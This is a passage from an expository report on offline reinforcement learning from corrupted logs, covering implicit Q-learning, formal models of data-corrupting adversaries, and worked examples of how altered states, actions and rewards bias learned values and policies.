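# Offline reinforcement learning from a corrupted behaviour policy

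## How a policy is learned from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on its action. The agent usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must learn a rule for acting without experimenting, using only a fixed log of past decisions and their results, such as the treatment histories of a hospital's patients or old runs of a robot arm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) recommends the approach for fields where live experiments are expensive or dangerous.

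An offline algorithm learns only from the log. If a sensor fails or an attacker edits some of the entries, the algorithm learns from an inaccurate record and cannot check it against what happened. Corrupted data harms the policy through the same steps that offline learning applies to clean data, so this section describes those steps first.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition distribution $P(s'|s,a)$ over next states, a reward $r$ with mean $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0+\gamma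 r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, and the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected return. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation defines each through the other:

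$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The difference $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of an action, that is, how much better it is than the policy's average in that state.

$Q$ is only the mean return, so an action that always gives a return of 5 has the same $Q$ as one that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The action-value distribution $D^\pi(s,a)$ distinguishes the two because it is the whole distribution of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, a method based on this distribution.

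### The log and the policy behind it

An offline dataset is a fixed collection of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In the clean dataset $b$, states follow a distribution $p_b(s)$, actions follow the behaviour policy $\pi_b(a|s)$, rewards follow $\rho_b(r|s,a)$, and next states follow the environment's transition distribution $P$. Nobody needs to have written the behaviour policy down. If the data come from forty doctors treating patients, $\pi_b$ is the mixture of what the forty did.

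To learn a better policy than $\pi_b$, an algorithm has to estimate what would have happened under different choices. Q-learning, the classic method, does this by regression. For each record, it computes the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The maximum is over every action available in $s'$, including actions that the data doesn't contain for that state, whose values the network has to extrapolate.

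Suppose ten actions in some state all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the target uses the largest. The overestimate then passes to the previous state, and from there to the one before it. If every step adds the same amount, the total overestimate approaches $1.5/(1-\gamma)$, or about 150 at $\gamma=0.99$.

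An online agent would try the overrated action, collect the poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent cannot make this correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained an actor-critic algorithm (one that learns a policy and a value function together) on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The return rose at first and then fell sharply during training. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so the problem was not ordinary overfitting. The usual stabilisers from online learning, such as a second Q network or a slowly updated copy of the first, reduce the overestimation a little but do not remove its cause, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

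### Two remedies, and what both assume

One remedy keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the targets rarely involve unfamiliar actions. This needs a measure of closeness, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi_b(a|s)\big].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to an action that $\pi_b$ never takes. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Total variation is a simpler measure, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' action probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is also the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions.

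Keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy can limit how well it performs. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random. Every action is then in the data, so a learner could safely commit to the best one, but a KL constraint forces it to keep acting partly at random.

The other remedy is pessimism, which means lowering value estimates where the data provide little evidence for them. An algorithm can train several Q networks, treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and subtract a multiple of it from the estimate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the training loss that pushes values down for actions outside the data and up for actions inside it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing the targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain.

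Both remedies rely on the log being accurate. A constraint towards $\pi_b$ relies on the recorded actions being the ones actually taken. An uncertainty penalty tends to be smallest where records are dense, whether or not they are correct, although conflicting records can also make the networks' estimates diverge, which some corruption-robust methods exploit. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, warn that tying a policy to a corrupted data distribution can greatly reduce its performance or pull it away from the original objective.

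### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn a policy from a log is to copy the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning does this by ignoring the rewards and fitting $\pi$ to maximise the average of $\log\pi(a|s)$ over the log, which is ordinary supervised learning. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the result is the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Unseen actions cause no problems because the method doesn't estimate values.

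A cloned policy is about as good as the people or programs that produced the log, and often a little worse. Small errors carry it into states that the log hardly contains, where it makes more errors. Levine and colleagues show that even if every logged action is optimal, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states like those in the log. If the learner could collect new expert labels for the states it visits, the bound would grow as $H\epsilon$.

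Cloning holds up well against corruption. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the records, cloning lost only 0.4% of its performance on average. But it doesn't use future returns, so its performance is lower to begin with.

### Implicit Q-learning, step by step

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) designed IQL to improve on the logged behaviour without evaluating $Q$ at any action outside the data. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) takes its value estimates from IQL. Robust IQL (RIQL) and TRACER, two methods built for corrupted logs, start from IQL's losses.

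IQL trains three functions. The first is $Q$, with the loss

$$L_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim b}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V_\psi(s')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The maximum over next actions has gone, and a learned state value $V_\psi(s')$ stands in its place. Something still has to make that value reflect good actions and not average ones, and this is the job of the second loss:

$$L_V(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim b}\Big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a)-V_\psi(s)\big)\Big],\qquad L_2^\tau(u)=|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

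Here $Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q_\theta$. In practice the algorithm keeps two Q networks and uses the smaller estimate. The loss is an asymmetric squared error, with weight $\tau$ where $Q$ lies above $V$ and $1-\tau$ where it lies below. At $\tau=0.5$ the minimiser is the mean. A larger $\tau$ gives an upper expectile, which is closer to the values of the better actions.

If the log contains two actions equally often in some state, with $Q$ values of 0 and 10, the minimiser is $10\tau$, so $V$ is 7 at $\tau=0.7$ and 9 at $\tau=0.9$. If the better action appears in only one record out of ten, $V$ drops to about 2.1 at $\tau=0.7$ and to 5 at $\tau=0.9$. The expectile therefore depends on how often the log contains each action as well as on the actions' values. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, the learned value approaches that of the best action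 with nonzero probability under $\pi_b$, which is 10 in both cases here. But the optimisation gets harder as $\tau$ rises, so they treat $\tau$ as a setting to tune.

The method learns a separate $V$ because an asymmetric loss applied directly to the targets for $Q$ would favour high targets even when they came from lucky transitions. The squared error in $L_Q$ averages over the randomness in the next state, so the expectile in $L_V$ compares only actions.

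The third step extracts a policy:

$$L_\pi(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim b}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a)-V_\psi(s))\big)\,\log\pi_\phi(a|s)\Big].$$

The original paper prints this loss without the minus sign. It is behaviour cloning with a weight on every record. At $\beta=3$, a record with an advantage of 1 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0, and a record with an advantage of −1 counts about a twentieth as much. Because the exponential grows quickly, Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100. Training $Q$ and $V$ doesn't use the policy, so the policy can be trained alongside them or afterwards.

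The general name for the scheme is weighted imitation. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) groups IQL with several older algorithms, such as advantage-weighted regression (AWR), because they share this form of policy loss.

The weights can matter a great deal. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots, Kostrikov and colleagues report total scores over nine locomotion datasets of 466.7 for behaviour cloning and 692.4 for IQL, on a scale where 100 per dataset is roughly expert level. Much of the gap comes from mixed-quality logs. On one log of a hopping robot, cloning scored 18.1 and IQL 94.7. In four medium and large mazes, where hardly any logged run goes all the way from start to goal, cloning scored zero and IQL between 39.6 and 71.2. The algorithm has to join pieces of different runs in these mazes, which is possible only with a value function that passes information backwards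 through the states. On a set of kitchen tasks, the two methods nearly tied, at 154.5 for cloning and 159.8 for IQL.

### The policy that IQL imitates

Fix a state $s$ and take the expectation over clean data. The policy loss in that state is

$$-\sum_a \pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)\,\log\pi(a|s).$$

The factors in front of the logarithm are non-negative numbers. Divide them by their sum $Z(s)$ and they form a probability distribution:

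$$\pi_E(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big).$$

The loss is then $Z(s)$ times the cross-entropy between $\pi_E$ and $\pi$, which is smallest when $\pi = \pi_E$. So IQL imitates $\pi_E$.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, arrived at the same form from the other end. They asked for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the policy that collected the data, and solved with a Lagrange multiplier. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of IQL's.) A short identity, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves for rewards in place of advantages, shows why the answers match:

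$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z(s).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the left side is largest at $\pi=\pi_E$. IQL therefore includes the "stay close" remedy, although none of its losses has a constraint.

$V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels out of $\pi_E$. It still affects $Q$ through the targets, and it affects how much weight each state gets when the network cannot fit all of them at once.

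The behaviour policy does not cancel. For any two actions that the log contains,

$$\frac{\pi_E(a_1|s)}{\pi_E(a_2|s)}=\frac{\pi_b(a_1|s)}{\pi_b(a_2|s)}\;\exp\big(\beta\,[A(s,a_1)-A(s,a_2)]\big).$$

Suppose $a_1$ is better by 1 and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time. At $\beta=3$ the target policy takes it about 17% of the time, and at $\beta=10$, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for the mazes, 99.6%. At $\beta=0$ the target is $\pi_b$, which is behaviour cloning. As $\beta$ grows, the target concentrates on the best action in the log, but no value of $\beta$ gives positive probability to an action whose probability under $\pi_b$ is exactly zero. Hu shows that as the good action's probability in the data approaches zero, the KL divergence from the policy based on the advantages alone to the target policy of weighted imitation grows without bound.

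The target policy therefore has $\pi_b$ as a factor. If the actions in the log follow a different distribution, that factor is wrong even when every advantage is exact.

### Robustness in training and at test time

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature. Yang, Zhong and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work concerns test-time robustness, where the algorithm learns from clean data and the finished policy has to cope with disturbances or attacks while it acts. In training-time robustness, the algorithm learns from a corrupted log, and the policy is judged by its return in an uncorrupted environment. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that test-time defences do not carry over to a corrupted log, which is plausible, since those defences are designed for clean training data. The discussion from here on concerns training-time robustness.

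In this report, a log is corrupted if a person or a fault has altered any of its entries, even if it records expert runs. Some researchers use the word differently. Hu applies it to logs full of poor actions, and Kostrikov and colleagues describe a maze dataset of 1 optimal run and 99 random ones as corrupted by suboptimal actions. That dataset is clean in the sense used here, because the random runs happened as recorded.

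## The clean and the corrupted distributions of a dataset

A corrupted log $B$ is a clean log $b$ in which a fault or an attacker has changed some records. IQL then takes every average over $B$ instead of $b$, so a corrupted distribution replaces each clean one.

| Element of a record | Clean log | Corrupted log |
|---|---|---|
| State | $p_b(s)$ | $p_B(s)$ |
| Action, given the state | $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ | $\pi_B(a\mid s)$ |
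| Reward, given state and action | $\rho_b(r\mid s,a)$ | $\rho_B(r\mid s,a)$ |
| Next state, given state and action | $P(s'\mid s,a)$ | $P_B(s'\mid s,a)$ |

The corrupted distributions describe what stands in a record drawn at random from $B$. For actions,

$$\pi_B(a|s)=\Pr(\text{recorded action}=a\mid\text{recorded state}=s).$$

Editing the actions changes $\pi_B$. Editing only the states usually changes it too, because the same actions are then paired with different states. Editing states or actions can also change $\rho_B$ and $P_B$, even if every reward and next state in the log is correct, because those rewards and next states are then paired with different states or actions.

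The environment determines $\rho_b$ and $P$ in the clean log, so any other clean log from that environment would share them. But $p_b$ and $\pi_b$ depend on who collected the data. Someone who knows the environment might therefore notice that $\rho_B$ is impossible, whereas almost any $\pi_B$ could be a real agent's policy.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues define $\pi_B(a \mid s)$ as the number of records with state $s$ and action $a$ divided by the number with state $s$. In a short log, these ratios differ from $\pi_b$ even without corruption. If states are continuous, most occur only once, so the single action recorded there gets probability 1. Below, $\pi_B$ means the distribution that the ratios approach as the log grows while the corruption stays the same.

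The papers use different letters for these quantities. Yang, Zhong and colleagues write $\pi_\mu$ for $\pi_b$ and $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ for $\pi_B$, and Yang, Wang and colleagues write the clean reward distribution as plain $\rho$. Theory papers use $\epsilon$ for the share of altered records, which this report calls $c$, but benchmark papers use it for the size of each alteration.

### A policy that nobody followed

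In the notation table of their TRACER paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues describe $\pi_B$ as the behaviour policy "used to collect corrupted data", but their main text treats the recorded actions as draws from a corrupted distribution. Only the second description is correct when somebody alters a log after its collection, because the agent followed $\pi_b$ throughout and $\pi_B$ arose when the entries changed. In their own experiments, they alter part of an existing log of a simulated robot without running a second robot.

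The first reading also wrongly implies that each reward and next state in the log resulted from the action recorded with it. That would be true if an agent had acted according to $\pi_B$. The log would then have $\rho_B=\rho_b$ and $P_B=P$, and it would be a clean log from a different agent. Altering states or actions after the fact breaks the link between an action and its consequences.

### An example with two states

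Suppose a log contains two equally common states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, left and right. The agent went left 90% of the time in $s_1$ and 10% of the time in $s_2$.

Now a fault swaps the state label in a randomly chosen 30% of the records and leaves everything else alone. Of the records that now carry the label $s_1$, 70% really come from $s_1$ and 30% from $s_2$, so

$$\pi_B(\text{left}|s_1)=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66,$$

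although nobody touched an action. Suppose instead that the state labels stay correct and the fault replaces 30% of the action labels with a fair coin flip. Then

$$\pi_B(\text{left}|s_1)=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78.$$

| | Clean | 30% of states swapped | 30% of actions random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of left in $s_1$ | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Probability of left in $s_2$ | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
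| Mislabelled share of the records "$s_1$, left" | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Mislabelled share of the records "$s_1$, right" | 0% | 79% | 61% |

The bottom row shows how badly the damage can concentrate. The agent rarely went right in $s_1$, so the log has few genuine records of it. It went right often in $s_2$, and the swap moves many of those records under the label $s_1$. The reward distribution for going right in $s_1$ becomes

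$$\rho_B(r|s_1,\text{right})\approx0.21\,\rho_b(r|s_1,\text{right})+0.79\,\rho_b(r|s_2,\text{right}),$$

and $P_B$ is a mixture with the same weights. A learner that wants to know whether the unusual action is better than the usual one gets most of its evidence from the wrong state, which biases its value estimates.

### Who may alter what

In the example, a fault corrupts records at random, regardless of their contents. Theoretical work usually allows for an adversary, and corruption models differ in what the adversary can see and change.

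In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary alters the dataset after it has been collected. It inspects all $N$ clean records, picks any $cN$ of them and replaces each with an arbitrary state, action, reward and next state. The learner receives the altered dataset with no indication of which records have changed.

Zhang and colleagues connect this model with the name of the statistician Peter Huber, but Huber's contamination model often has a slightly different meaning, as it does for Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, each sample is clean with probability $1-c$ and comes from the adversary otherwise. If $q_b$ is the distribution of whole clean records and $g$ is the adversary's distribution, the log follows

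$$q_B=(1-c)\,q_b+c\,g.$$

For the actions, this gives

$$\pi_B(a|s)=(1-c_s)\,\pi_b(a|s)+c_s\,g(a|s),\qquad c_s=\frac{c\,g(s)}{(1-c)\,p_b(s)+c\,g(s)},$$

where $c_s$ is the share of bad records among those that carry the label $s$. Both faults in the example have this form, with $c_s=0.3$ in each state because the states are equally common.

When they are not, $c_s$ can be far larger than $c$. Suppose $s_1$ makes up 90% of the clean log and $s_2$ 10%, and 30% of the state labels are again swapped. Mislabelled records from $s_1$ then account for 79% of the records labelled $s_2$. The recorded probability of going left in $s_2$ rises from 0.10 to about 0.74, so the agent appears to have usually gone left there when it rarely did. An adversary can cause this deliberately. With a budget of 5%, it can supply 84% of the records for a state that makes up 1% of the clean data.

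The replacement adversary can also remove evidence. In the original example, the agent goes right in $s_1$ in only 5% of all records. An adversary that inspects the log can relabel those records as left, which makes $\pi_B(\text{right}|s_1)=0$. A Huber adversary with the same 5% can only add records. If they all go left in $s_1$, the probability of right falls from 0.10 to about 0.09. This difference matters for weighted imitation because its target policy gives no probability to an action missing from the log.

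In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) assume that the data is corrupted during collection. At each step, the adversary sees the state and the chosen action, then changes the reward and the next state before the data collector sees them. The collector responds to the false next state, so everything later in the run changes too. Ye and colleagues argue that comparing individual records with their clean versions therefore makes little sense, since a difference at step 50 may come from an alteration at step 3. Instead, they measure the gap between the corrupted and clean Bellman targets and sum it over all steps and runs.

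The paper describes corruption of a fixed fraction of the data as a special case of its model, but also stresses that its setting differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. The special-case claim holds for corrupted rewards and next states but not for relabelled actions, because the adversary in the paper's model never changes an action that the collector chose.

| Model | When the adversary acts | What it may change | Limit |
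|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (Zhang and colleagues) | After collection, with all records in view | Whole records | At most $cN$ records |
| Huber mixture (Pollatos and colleagues) | When the data are drawn | Whole records | Each record is bad with probability $c$ |
| During collection (Ye and colleagues) | At every step, before the collector sees the outcome | Rewards and next states | Total gap in the Bellman targets |
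| Cumulative (Yang, Zhong and colleagues) | Not specified | All four elements | $\zeta$, with any number of records altered |

### The cumulative corruption level

A share $c$ says how many records changed but not by how much. If a cheap sensor adds a little noise to every reading, then $c=1$, and a bound that depends only on $c$ is useless. Yang, Zhong and colleagues therefore allow every record to change and measure the total effect:

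$$\zeta=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2\zeta_i+\log\zeta_i'\big).$$

The first part, $\zeta_i$, covers rewards and next states. It is an upper limit on the difference between the clean and the corrupted Bellman target at record $i$, whichever value function $V$ with values between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ one puts into the target. ($R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.) For a given record, the worst case works out as

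$$\zeta_i=|r-\tilde r|+\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\tilde P),$$

where $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ are the corrupted reward and next-state distribution for that record, and TV is the total variation distance. (Yang, Zhong and colleagues leave out the $\gamma$ in front of $V$, which makes little difference when $\gamma$ is near 1.) At $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, changing a reward by 1 adds 1 to $\zeta_i$, while sending the record to an entirely different next state adds 100.

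This measure is crude for continuous states because $\zeta_i$, taken literally, reflects whether a next state has moved but not how far. In a deterministic simulator, the true next state is a single point, so the total variation distance is 1 whether the logged state is one millimetre away or on the other side of the room.

The second part, $\zeta'_i$, covers states and actions. For every action $a$, it is an upper limit on both $\pi_B(a|s_i)/\pi_b(a|s_i)$ and its inverse. If nobody alters states or actions, the two policies agree, so $\zeta_i'=1$ and its logarithm is 0. In the swapped-label example, going right in $s_1$ has the largest ratio, $0.34/0.10=3.4$, with a logarithm of about 1.22. With random action labels, the ratio is 2.2 and the logarithm 0.79. If an adversary removes an action from a state altogether, the ratio is infinite, and so is $\zeta$, even if the adversary removed only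 5% of the records.

The logarithm makes large ratios count for less, but unaltered records can still contribute to the sum. $\pi_B(\cdot|s_1)$ depends on all records labelled $s_1$, so an unaltered record in that group also contributes 1.22. Yang, Zhong and colleagues remark that altering a share $c$ of the log gives $\zeta\le cN$. In the example, $cN$ is $0.3N$, but the action part of $\zeta$ alone is about $1.22N$, so the inequality can't hold in general. This affects comparisons between theorems that use $\zeta$ and those that use $c$.

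Ye and colleagues use $\zeta$ for a different quantity, which has no term for actions. They also assume that the total reward of a run is at most 1, so a completely altered record counts for about 1 rather than 100.

### The corruptions used in benchmarks

Yang, Zhong and colleagues designed a procedure for corrupting a log, which TRACER's experiments also use. They normally alter one of the four elements in a randomly chosen 30% of a D4RL log's records.

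Random corruption simulates faults. It adds noise, drawn uniformly from one standard deviation either side of zero, to every coordinate of states, actions and next states. It corrupts rewards more severely, replacing the original with a number drawn uniformly between −30 and 30, because algorithms tend to withstand small random errors in rewards.

Adding noise to the actions widens $\pi_B$ but doesn't change its mean in each state, unless the noisy actions are clipped to an allowed range. A deterministic policy trained with squared error estimates that mean, so this noise does it little harm given enough data. Adding noise to the states makes $\pi_B$ in each state an average of what the agent did in nearby states. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards or next states, so altering them can't affect it, which partly explains why it lost so little in the comparison described earlier.

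Adversarial corruption imitates an attacker. Yang, Zhong and colleagues first train an agent on the clean log with EDAC, a pessimistic algorithm that uses many Q networks. For each chosen record, they then use 100 small steps of gradient descent to search for the change that most reduces the value these networks assign, keeping every coordinate within one standard deviation of the original. When they corrupt the action, the log pairs an action to which the networks assign a low value with the reward and next state that followed the action actually taken. For rewards, they just reverse the sign at the standard scale.

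This attacker has more information than most real ones would, since it has the clean log and a value function trained on it. It is otherwise weaker than the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, because it can't choose which records to alter, changes only one element at a time, and must keep every altered element except rewards close to its original value. Good results against it are therefore no evidence that a method is safe against an adversary that concentrates all its corruption on one rare state.

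The share of corrupted records can also exceed the nominal rate. In the mixed attack, Yang, Zhong and colleagues draw a separate random set of records for each of the four elements, so at a rate of 0.2 per element, about 59% of records contain at least one altered entry. At 0.3, it would be 76%.

The way a dataset is stored also affects how many transitions an altered state corrupts. A file of separate records holds most states twice, as the next state of one record and the state of the following one. The benchmark alters only one copy, so comparing the two would expose the change if the records were still in order. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead store whole runs, in which each state appears once. Altering a state then changes the end of one transition and the start of the next. If 30% of the stored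 states change independently, about 51% of transitions have at least one wrong state.

### Problems that resemble corruption

**Poor behaviour.** An agent that actually goes left 66% of the time in $s_1$ produces the same action frequencies as the swapped labels do. But each of its rewards was earned by the action recorded with it, so a learner can find out from the log that going right would have been better. Yang, Zhong and colleagues observe a similar division in imitation learning research, where some methods deal with corrupted demonstrations and others with a mixture of expert and non-expert ones.

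A **shift between policies** occurs when a learned policy visits states and chooses actions in different proportions from the policy behind the log. This shift causes the overestimation described earlier, even when the data are clean. It depends on the policy being learned and changes during training, whereas the difference between $b$ and $B$ exists before training starts. Pollatos and colleagues work in a setting with a further kind of shift, in which the environment reacts to the policy. For example, a recommendation system can change its users' tastes, so that a log that was accurate when recorded no longer describes them. They treat corruption by an adversary as separate from both kinds of shift.

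**Hidden confounding.** Every entry is true, so correcting entries would not help, but the log omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill, and the records don't show which. Without a particular drug, 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones recover, and the drug raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In the log, 36% of treated patients and 74% of untreated ones recover, so a drug that helps both groups appears harmful.

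Corruption can create confounding, though. Swapping the state labels makes the true state a hidden variable that influenced both the action and the reward. This is why 79% of the records for going right in $s_1$ come from the wrong state, but only 5% of those for going left.

A badly chosen reward does not by itself corrupt a dataset. If a company rewards a system for clicks when it wants satisfied customers, and the log records every click correctly, then $\rho_B=\rho_b$. The mismatch is between $\rho_b$ and what the company wanted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues give the example of annotators who, by mistake or on purpose, assign higher rewards to harmful answers from a language model. The recorded rewards are corrupt if the annotators depart from sound instructions, but if they faithfully follow bad instructions, the log is accurate and the instructions are at fault.

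### A broken sensor and an overridden action

The definitions are harder to apply when the corruption happens while the agent is acting. In the earlier example with two equally common states, a faulty sensor might swap the states in 30% of its readings, and the agent would see the same wrong readings that go into the log. If the agent goes left 90% of the time when the reading is $s_1$, the log shows $\pi_B(\text{left}|s_1)=0.9$, but the agent goes left only 66% of the time when the true state is $s_1$.

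These are the numbers from the first example, swapped. An accurate log would give 0.66, and the log with the wrong states gives 0.9. The second log is better for copying the agent's intended rule, because it pairs each action with the reading that prompted it.

The rewards and next states are still mixtures, but more even ones. The agent knew nothing about the true state beyond the reading, so 30% of the records labelled $s_1$ come from $s_2$ whichever action it chose. The extreme 79% and the confounding are both gone. The effect of a fault on a log therefore depends on whether it occurred before or after the agent read the sensor.

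The clean log could be either an accurate account of the same run or the log of a run in which the sensor had worked. The two are identical if the log was tampered with after the run, but here they differ, with $\pi_b(\text{left}|s_1)$ equal to 0.66 in one and 0.9 in the other. The accurate account fits the definition of $b$ better, since the other run never took place. Ye and colleagues avoid the choice by comparing the corrupted Bellman targets with those of the uncorrupted environment.

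Whether a log is corrupt can depend on where the new policy will run. If the policy will use the same faulty sensor, it will act on the same kind of readings, so the log represents its task accurately. (The readings may no longer satisfy the Markov assumption, but that is a separate problem.) If engineers repair the sensor first, the same log is corrupt.

An overridden action raises the same issue. Suppose a safety controller steps in 30% of the time and picks left or right by a coin flip, whatever the agent commanded. In $s_1$ the agent commands left 90% of the time, but the machine goes left only 78% of the time. A log of what the machine did is clean, and its behaviour policy is that of the agent and the controller together. A log of the commands is clean only if the controller stays in place. The controller is then part of the environment, and a command to go left has the consequences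 that the log shows. If someone removes the controller, the action entries are corrupt, because 15% of the records in which the agent commanded right in $s_1$ show the consequences of going left.

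## How corruption biases value estimates

IQL estimates $Q(s,a)$ by averaging the targets $r+\gamma V(s')$ over the records labelled $s$ and $a$. Zero-mean noise in the rewards cancels out given enough records, but a change in the average biases the estimate, and the Bellman equation carries that bias back to every earlier state. The size of the bias depends on which element of a record is wrong.

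### Rewards and next states

For a fixed policy $\pi$, write the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an operator:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}$ be the same operator with $\rho_B$ and $P_B$ in place of the clean distributions. The true values satisfy $Q=\mathcal TQ$ and the learned ones satisfy $\tilde Q=\tilde{\mathcal T}\tilde Q$. Their difference has two parts:

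$$\tilde Q-Q=\big(\tilde{\mathcal T}\tilde Q-\mathcal T\tilde Q\big)+\big(\mathcal T\tilde Q-\mathcal TQ\big).$$

The first bracket is the error in the target. Suppose it is at most $\delta$ for every state and action. The second bracket is the value error one step later, discounted once, so it is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value error. If $E$ is that largest error, then $E\le\delta+\gamma E$, and so

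$$E\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $100\delta$. If every recorded reward is 0.1 too high, every value is 10 too high, so the bound can't be improved in general. That error is harmless when runs never end, because every action gains the same amount. When runs can end early, it makes long runs look better than they are.

The bound also applies to IQL's expectile if the states and actions are uncorrupted, because raising every $Q$ by at most $x$ raises the expectile by at most $x$.

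Applying the equation for $\tilde Q-Q$ repeatedly shows that the exact error for a fixed policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum of the target errors along the path $\pi$ takes from $(s,a)$. False records at state-action pairs that $\pi$ never reaches don't affect its value.

Corrupted next states usually bias value estimates more than corrupted rewards do. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, so its value is 100. If a fault replaces 1% of the rewards with 0, the estimate drops to 99. If the fault instead replaces 1% of the next states with a dead end worth 0, each false transition removes all later rewards from the estimate, not just one. The estimate then satisfies $V=1+0.99\times0.99\,V$, which gives about 50.

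Some reward corruption changes the value estimates a lot without changing which action is best. Suppose that in state $s_1$ of the two-state example, left earns 1, right earns 0, and each run ends after one action. If a fault flips the sign of a random 30% of rewards, the mean for left becomes $0.7-0.3=0.4$ and the mean for right stays at 0. The gap shrinks by more than half, but left is still better. The order reverses only when the fault flips more than half of the rewards.

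An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt needs to corrupt fewer of them. Records of taking left in $s_1$ make up 45% of the log, so corrupting 30% of the log is enough to flip the rewards in two thirds of those records. The mean reward for left is then $-1/3$, and right looks better.

In the random reward attack of Yang, Zhong and colleagues, the false rewards average zero, so the attack multiplies every expected reward by 0.7 without changing their order. The difficulty is the variance, which is about 90, so a single state and action needs roughly 9,000 records to bring the standard error of its mean reward down to 0.1. This helps explain why smaller random errors in the rewards did so little harm.

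### Action and state labels

Now suppose the rewards are correct and a fault replaces 30% of the action labels with a coin flip. Half of those flips happen to give the right label, so 15% of the labels end up wrong. Among all records from $s_1$:

- 76.5% are left and carry the label left, with reward 1.
- 1.5% are right but carry the label left, with reward 0.
- 13.5% are left but carry the label right, with reward 1.
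- 8.5% are right and carry the label right, with reward 0.

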